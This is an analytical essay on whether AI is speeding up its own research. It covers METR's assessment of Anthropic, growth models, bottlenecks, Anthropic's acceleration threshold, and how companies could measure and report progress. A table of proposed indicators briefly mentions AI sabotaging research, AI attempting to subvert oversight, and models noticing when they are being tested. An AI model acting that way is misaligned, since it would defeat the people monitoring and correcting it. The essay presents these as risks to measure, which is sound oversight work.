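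He thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops are short. For example, an AI agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. The scaffold is the software that organises the agent's work and gives it tools, but it is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so these gains would probably run out unless the underlying model also improved. Better designs for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

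The training run is the clearest example. Suppose a company spends three months on research and three months training the model. If AI made the research infinitely fast, the training would still take three months, so the company would complete four cycles a year instead of two. This is Amdahl's law again, with training in place of the human tasks.

Halving the cycle could more than double the pace of progress, though, because instant research could also put many more good ideas into each training run. A three-month minimum limits how often improvements can build on one another, but several doublings of software efficiency could arrive in a single cycle. The doublings of less than three months in the worked example for r = 1.5 are therefore still possible, but they would come in a few large jumps instead of a smooth curve.

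Chan and colleagues describe two ways round long training runs. A company can keep improving an existing model through post-training, which follows the main training run. It can also use better algorithms to reach the same level of ability with less training. If training became twice as efficient, the company could train an equally good model in six weeks or use the full three months to train a better one, but it could not get both benefits in full. Companies can also study ideas for the next model while the current one trains, but that research has to rely on the older model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back, and they think it is unclear how far the workarounds can go.

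Ord expects growth in any explosion to begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, generation time falls and growth speeds up. When generation time reaches its minimum, growth may settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as software approaches its limits. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress each year. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times for the main training run and for post-training.

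### How many AIs can usefully work at once

Millions of AI researchers would help only if they could work on different things. Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that design the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm.

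Even teams that avoid duplication have to wait for results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many of them there are, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests at the same time. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work.

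What automation would then do depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ordinary growth model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

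We cannot tell from past growth rates which of these applies to AI, because companies have probably never had so many researchers that they ran out of ways to divide the work. So an explosion on fixed inputs would require an r above 1, but that might not be enough.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion settings, each of which can only be 0 or 1. There would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to try, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Within a single experiment, many calculations also have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips can run more experiments side by side but cannot shorten that sequence.

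New copies of an AI researcher can start work with everything the other copies know, without the years of education people need, and they can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-off increase in how many can usefully work together. For now, though, copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

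Trammell's argument gives convincing reason to doubt that 20 million AI researchers would do 20 million researchers' worth of work. But it does little to show where the limit lies, and he acknowledges that researchers have barely studied that question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

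### Data and answers that AI can check

AI models got much of their knowledge from text that people wrote. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to once the model is better than they are.

Developers have partly replaced this material with data that the models generate themselves. In mathematics and programming, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful approaches. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, a thousand attempts will give about ten correct solutions, and training on those can raise its success rate. The model can then work on problems that were previously too hard for it. The new information comes from the check.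 Without it, the model would train on the 990 wrong answers along with the ten correct ones, and would mostly learn to repeat its own mistakes.

AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result improves. But checking a research idea often requires an experiment, so the shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of compute for experiments. Experiments on large models need the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite the more optimistic argument that most progress in algorithms has come from getting more out of the same data. If that continues, a fixed supply of text would not necessarily stop the software loop.

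Outside programming and mathematics, feedback is slower and less reliable. Biologists may have to wait for cells to grow, and robots need data about physical movement that the internet mostly lacks. Ord thinks performance may level off wherever there is no clean, automatic way to rate a model's answers. If so, even an AI with unlimited computing power might not surpass people at everything. Self-improvement could be very fast in programming and mathematics while other abilities lag well behind.

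### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more sweeping objection in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that much of human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He also argues that people's environment currently limits their intelligence more than their brains do. If he is right, something else would soon limit an AI that improved only its own "brain".

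In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's complaint that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower, with an almost supernatural ability to shape the world. Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also compared the civilisation of 2017 with that of 1517, when much of modern technology would have looked like magic.

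The chimpanzee comparison is a good reply to the claim that better brains make little difference. The comparison with 1517 seems to support Chollet more, because human brains hardly changed in those five centuries. The knowledge, tools and institutions around them did change, and building those took a long time.

Yudkowsky also pointed to AI's very fast recent progress at the board game Go, which had not required an AI to redesign itself. Go is an unusually favourable case for his side because the rules are the whole environment, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with a clear winner. Chollet's objection is stronger in drug development or robotics, where the environment takes time to respond. AI research falls between Go and these fields. Its environment consists largely of code and chips, which AI systems can work with directly, but large experiments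 and training runs still take weeks or months.

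## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The companies can partly measure whether slow experiments and long training runs hold AI research back in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on AI's share of their research, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

Some of these figures describe research uplift, meaning how many times more research labour people effectively supply with AI help than without it. Others describe the pace of progress, meaning how fast AI capability rises compared with an earlier period. The pace rises by less than the uplift because research also needs chips and ideas get harder to find. If a company's researchers get five times as much done, its models may improve only about one and a half times as fast.

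### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is an imperfect proxy for research, because a line that tidies up a test counts as much as a line that changes how a model learns, and somebody still has to decide what the code should do.

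Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output would not have risen as much. Kwa (2026), at METR, tried to estimate the increase and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tested. Others at METR disagree.

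The result depends on its assumptions. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power equal to its weight and multiplies the results. If coding has a weight of one third in research, eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa assumed that a line of code today is as good and concise as one written before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift is only about 1.6.

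Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it covers research and development work as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that the share of this work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be too high if those models tend to overrate AI's contribution.

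Even at face value, 26% is not enough for a large acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A larger speed-up would require AI to help people with the other 74%.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. A company could meet this definition without its models improving any faster, because the definition concerns the kind of task a system can do. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI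 researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

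METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Its data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and the company's spending on running AI agents. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's account of this access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

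METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share this judgement, though some disagreement remained.

The main published measurement behind it uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

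The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be the better figure for Anthropic.

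Some of the acceleration is visible only inside Anthropic. Between July and October 2026, the company finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

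The index could mislead in either direction. It consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and AI may improve fastest at these. The figure of 1.9 also depends on the assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. In its list of limitations, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

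### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is a large effect but smaller than the doubling.

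Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people do research and seldom contributes on its own, which is consistent with the modest share of work on the Automation Index. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

The team also looked for bottlenecks in the loop and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the shortage of chips for experiments is not yet as severe as the most pessimistic estimates imply. But METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it got more detailed information. A bottleneck could also slow progress a good deal without preventing it.

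The result surprised people who had studied the question. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, it would require enormous growth in some other input. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Staff reports of twelvefold productivity

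Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates. In interviews and informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had put the gain from Claude Mythos 5 at about half that, The Indian Express reports.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. Someone who finishes an analysis in an hour instead of a day and a half may still have to wait for chips to run the next experiment. People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. An employee might make ten charts with AI when one would have been enough, and the extra nine would add little to the research.

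Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. The reviewers objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Controlled trials avoid that problem by timing people at work. In a trial in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tools they used are now long out of date, and METR (2026) believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. But its later data are very weak evidence of the size of the gain. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. Timing also became unreliable for developers who ran several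 AI agents at once, as many people now do to get the most from AI.

So neither method gives a reliable figure for research uplift in late 2026. The remaining option is to infer the uplift from the pace of progress.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Her reasoning has four steps:

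1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all of the additional progress. She estimates that software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better software comes from research labour and from experiment compute. She assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which both matter about equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour.
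3. Labour must therefore have increased by the square of the acceleration in software, which gives a factor of about 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months the uplift has to be higher still just to maintain the new pace, so she settles on roughly 10.

She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Giving each researcher a team of ten would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

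The arithmetic of the first step is sound if training compute explains none of the acceleration. Suppose software and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the overall pace to double while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution has to rise from one half to one and a half, three times its old pace. If software supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, it has to go two and a half times as fast.

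However, the answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table below applies her first three steps to several values from METR's assessment, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace of progress | Uplift if software supplied half of earlier progress | Uplift if software supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 times | 9 | 6.3 |
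| 3 times | 25 | 16 |

METR would not be surprised by a value of either 1.3 or 3, and varying this assumption alone means the required uplift could range from about 2 to 25. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only 80% of the increase, software has to improve about 2.6 times as fast instead of 3 times, and the required uplift falls from 9 to about 7.

The second step's equal weights for labour and computing are a convenient guess. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two thirds of the weight in their own estimates. With that weighting, software progress rises with the cube root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires an 8- to 27-fold uplift. If labour has two thirds of the weight instead, a 2.8- to 5.2-fold uplift is enough.

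The Cobb-Douglas formula also leaves out a cap on research effort. When labour and compute are complements, a fixed stock of chips limits how far extra labour can raise that effort. With equal weights on labour and compute, AI labour alone could triple software progress under this cap only if the elasticity of substitution were above about 0.61. So if AI labour alone did triple progress at Anthropic, Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity must be wrong.

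That conclusion does not necessarily follow. METR's published statement of confidence is about training compute, and a company can shift chips to experiments without using more to train its models. If experiment compute grew faster than before, less of the acceleration would have to come from labour. AI also helps in ways that are not research labour, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers, which would raise the pace without making any researcher faster.

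The growth model can be used to test the last step, from 4–9 to about 10. This test assumes that software efficiency used to triple every year, and that a = 1 and b = 0.72, the values that go with r = 1.39. After three months at twice the old pace, software is about 1.3 times as good as it would have been at the old pace. New ideas are then about 1.2 times as hard to find, and keeping up the pace takes about 1.5 times as much labour, because labour has to rise with the square of the difficulty. The required uplift therefore rises from 4 to about 6. At three times the old pace, it rises from 9 to about 20 over the same period. After six months, the required uplift is about 9 at twice the old pace and about 44 at three times.

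Cotra's estimate of 10 lies well within this range. But the upper end casts doubt on the model, since nobody at Anthropic claims anything like a 44-fold uplift. Either software has not been improving three times as fast for that long, or ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as the example assumes, or something besides labour is contributing to the improvement.

Cotra notes that her figure matches the staff reports of a twelvefold uplift surprisingly well. The match adds little support, because her method could have produced almost any number from 2 to 40 and the polls are also weak evidence, but it does show that the two kinds of figure are compatible. If software supplied half of earlier progress, reversing her first three steps shows that a 12-fold uplift would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, compared with about 1.4 times for a threefold uplift and 1.2 times for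 a twofold one. Employees could therefore be right that they work many times faster even though the company's models improve only about twice as fast.

The general point that uplift has to exceed the pace of progress is much more certain than the tenfold figure. Cotra then extrapolates from the acceleration to superintelligence within a year, but this requires the gains to keep compounding, and a doubled pace doesn't show that they will.

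### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even a tenfold uplift could be a one-off gain that fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. The loop sustains itself only if it continues to raise research productivity fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that meeting that condition requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the uplift that engineers have reported, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. Productivity doubles every eight points at that rate and would double every five at 15%. They describe the calibration as tentative and add that the gain per point seems to have been rising.

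The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He also finds sharply diminishing returns behind the most impressive figures and reads OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop is weak.

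Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two estimates are not independent. Yet Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. This large gap shows how much the model's results depend on its input data. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

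A direct test of AI's research ability was also sobering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but they involve the open-ended research that standard tests mostly leave out.

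All three works predate METR's assessment. Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, METR presented the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as new in the same month, and Naam wrote in late September. METR's assessment challenges them to different degrees:

- It barely touches the finding by Kirgis and colleagues. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people, and an assistant that does the engineering well can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't produce an acceptable paper alone. Anthropic's newest internal models may also be better at research than the models in the study.
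- It directly challenges Naam's view that there is no acceleration to see. He was writing before METR had published anything about Anthropic's unreleased models, which strengthen the case for one. The low estimates of 1.1 and 1.4 still leave him some room.
- It makes the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues look dated without refuting it. METR measured progress at a company that was still adding chips and staff, whereas their condition asks what would happen if those inputs stopped growing.

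The staff polls suggest how their estimate might have changed. Employees reported about twice as much uplift from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. The gain per point would now be above the 15% threshold if the newer model is less than five points ahead on the index, and below the earlier 9% if it is more than eight points ahead. Repeating this comparison with measured uplift instead of quick polls would show whether the loop is close to sustaining itself.

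### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to watching for such an acceleration. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of the research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

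In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

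In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with it, gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. That did not establish a sustained doubling. In a stock market filing in the first week of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The September and November statements are compatible. The filing is about future models, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The estimates were rising with new models, from at least 1.5 in the Opus card to 1.7 in the Haiku card and 1.9 in METR's assessment, so a company that sees this trend can reasonably expect to reach 2 soon without having reached it yet. Filings of this kind are also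 supposed to warn investors about things that might go wrong, so the word "may" commits Anthropic to very little.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central judgement, that progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, comes close to the policy's wording, which covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. But METR's judgement is about well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. The baselines also differ, because METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times.

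In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might fail to do so in future, which matters more than the exact date of the crossing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on the day its report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stands against the threshold.

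## Can people measure AI progress while it is speeding up?

Even with eleven weeks and a lot of confidential data, METR could give only a wide range for Anthropic's acceleration. If progress speeds up further, measuring it will get harder, because AI systems will max out the tests sooner and more progress will happen during each week of delay.

### Tests that run out

A test saturates when the best systems answer nearly every question correctly, because it can then show little further improvement. Suppose a system goes from 50 to 90 correct answers out of 100 in one year. It can gain at most 10 more the next year, so its progress will appear to slow even if its ability is growing twice as fast.

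The time horizon has no built-in maximum, because METR can in principle always add longer tasks. But METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. A system with an even chance of solving each of those five would, trying each once, have more than a one-in-three chance of solving either at least four or at most one, so luck alone could make it look much stronger or weaker than it is. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to produce because METR has to time skilled people on them. Timing three people on a task that takes a working month means paying for about 500 hours of work.

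Companies' own tests have the same problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. They add that most tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, and few cover generating research ideas or choosing between them. In *wunan's shortform*, wunan relays a forum post saying that one Anthropic system card described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation. When tests no longer distinguish one model from the next, a company has to rely more on its staff's opinions, which are much weaker evidence.

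### Models and evidence that stay inside the company

Outsiders also see new models late. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, and the company had still not released it when METR published its assessment in November. During a four-month wait, outsiders would miss eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and more than three years' worth at ten times the old pace. A company can narrow this gap by reporting on models before it releases them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did so in August by covering Model 2 as well as Claude Mythos 5, but outsiders then depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

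Secrecy also limits the evidence available to the public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to thezvi, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

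The safety reason is serious. If AI-driven acceleration is dangerous, publishing how to produce it could spread the danger. But the same information is commercially valuable to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made any particular redaction for safety or for commercial reasons.

As a result, readers can't trace how METR got from its evidence to its conclusions. This matters because, as METR says, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have read it differently. The redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Thezvi backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could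 let lawmakers read the full report without giving it to competitors.

### How much progress a delay hides

The progress that happens during a delay equals the length of the delay multiplied by the pace of progress. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, an assessment that long would span what used to be 22 weeks of progress. At ten times the old pace, it would span what used to be 110 weeks of progress, or about two years.

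Writing and reviewing reports also takes time. Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models the company had on 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. If progress had been ten times as fast as before, the review would have described models that were out of date by what used to be three years of progress.

Averaging causes a further delay, because METR's figure of 1.9 covers about a year of growth. A shorter period would show changes sooner, but it would contain fewer models and give a less certain figure. As an illustration, if the pace had been 1.5 times the old one for nine months and then 3 times for three months, the average would be about 1.9, even though the current pace was 3 times the old one. A year's average would therefore mostly hide recent rises of the kind METR saw signs of.

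If AI progress sped up, people would have to measure it more often to keep the amount of progress between measurements the same. If progress became ten times faster, a quarterly report would have to come out every nine days.

### What companies could count

Measurements that frequent would have to come from data that companies collect as they work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people are still overseeing the work. The table lists what each indicator could show, who has the data, and one way the indicator could mislead.

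| Indicator | What it could show | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | How much research AI could do | Companies, outside testers | Real research is messier than a test |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | Companies, outside researchers | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Staged sabotage by AI | How much sabotage a company's monitoring catches | Companies | AI told to sabotage may behave unlike AI that chooses to |
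| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Companies, outside testers | Models may notice that they are in a test |
| Computing needed for a fixed score | Pace of software progress | Mostly companies | Doesn't show whether AI caused the gain |
| Staff surveys | Gains by team and type of work | Companies | People misjudge their own gains |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much people still decide | Companies | Staff may approve AI advice without checking it |
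| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing work to checking it | Companies | Hours of review don't show how careful it was |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether review catches mistakes | Companies | Counts only defects that somebody found |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether oversight needs to grow | Companies | Better detection raises the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Companies; outsiders can estimate | A growing company can automate and still hire |
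| How chips are divided between uses | A shift towards running AI researchers | Companies; outsiders can estimate | Some uses are hard to classify |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Companies | Moves with the size of training runs |
| What AI may do without approval | How much freedom AI has | Companies | Actual practice may differ from the rules |

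No single indicator is enough to show that AI is automating research. For example, a company that spends $6 on computing for every $4 on staff devotes 60% of its research spending to computing. If it doubles its computing spending to train a larger model, that share rises to 75%, although AI may be doing no more of the research than before. The rise would be better evidence of automation if researchers were also spending less time on coding and experiments and more of the chips were running AI agents. Chan and colleagues give a similar example for oversight, in which AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects.

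Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher, and it gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains in general. Surveys might still be useful for comparing teams. If capabilities staff report much larger gains than safety staff, that is a warning that safety research may fall behind, even if both figures are too high.

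Companies hold nearly all of this data and consider some of it sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company pulling ahead. For example, if five companies were progressing at the same pace and one tripled its pace, the average would rise by only 40%.

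*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a more basic problem, that nobody knows what value of these indicators would mean the risk was too high. It adds that counts of past defects lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

### METR's review of May 2026

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report did not adequately support it.

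METR criticized the staff survey's weak design and pointed out that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers without access to the responses would probably never have found. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it. METR's later assessment suggests that such a speedup was happening by October.

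METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had considered only the report's evidence. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field. METR then wrote a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, to account for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. METR noted that the report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

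The review therefore improved the argument, but the reassurance came partly from a few months of uneventful use, which is good evidence only about the particular model in use. If progress were ten times faster, three months would bring as much of it as two and a half years did at the old pace, and the company would already be using much stronger models.

### Reporting rules, auditors and embedded evaluators

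Chan and colleagues, in their paper on intelligence explosions, suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. The reports could include how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this when they estimated whether computing power would hold research back.

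Existing rules require less. Chan and colleagues cite California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They judge that current frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary need not cover the pace of progress.

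Auditors can check what a company reports, but only within the terms the company accepts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company with a veto can block an unfavourable review, and readers might never learn that it existed.

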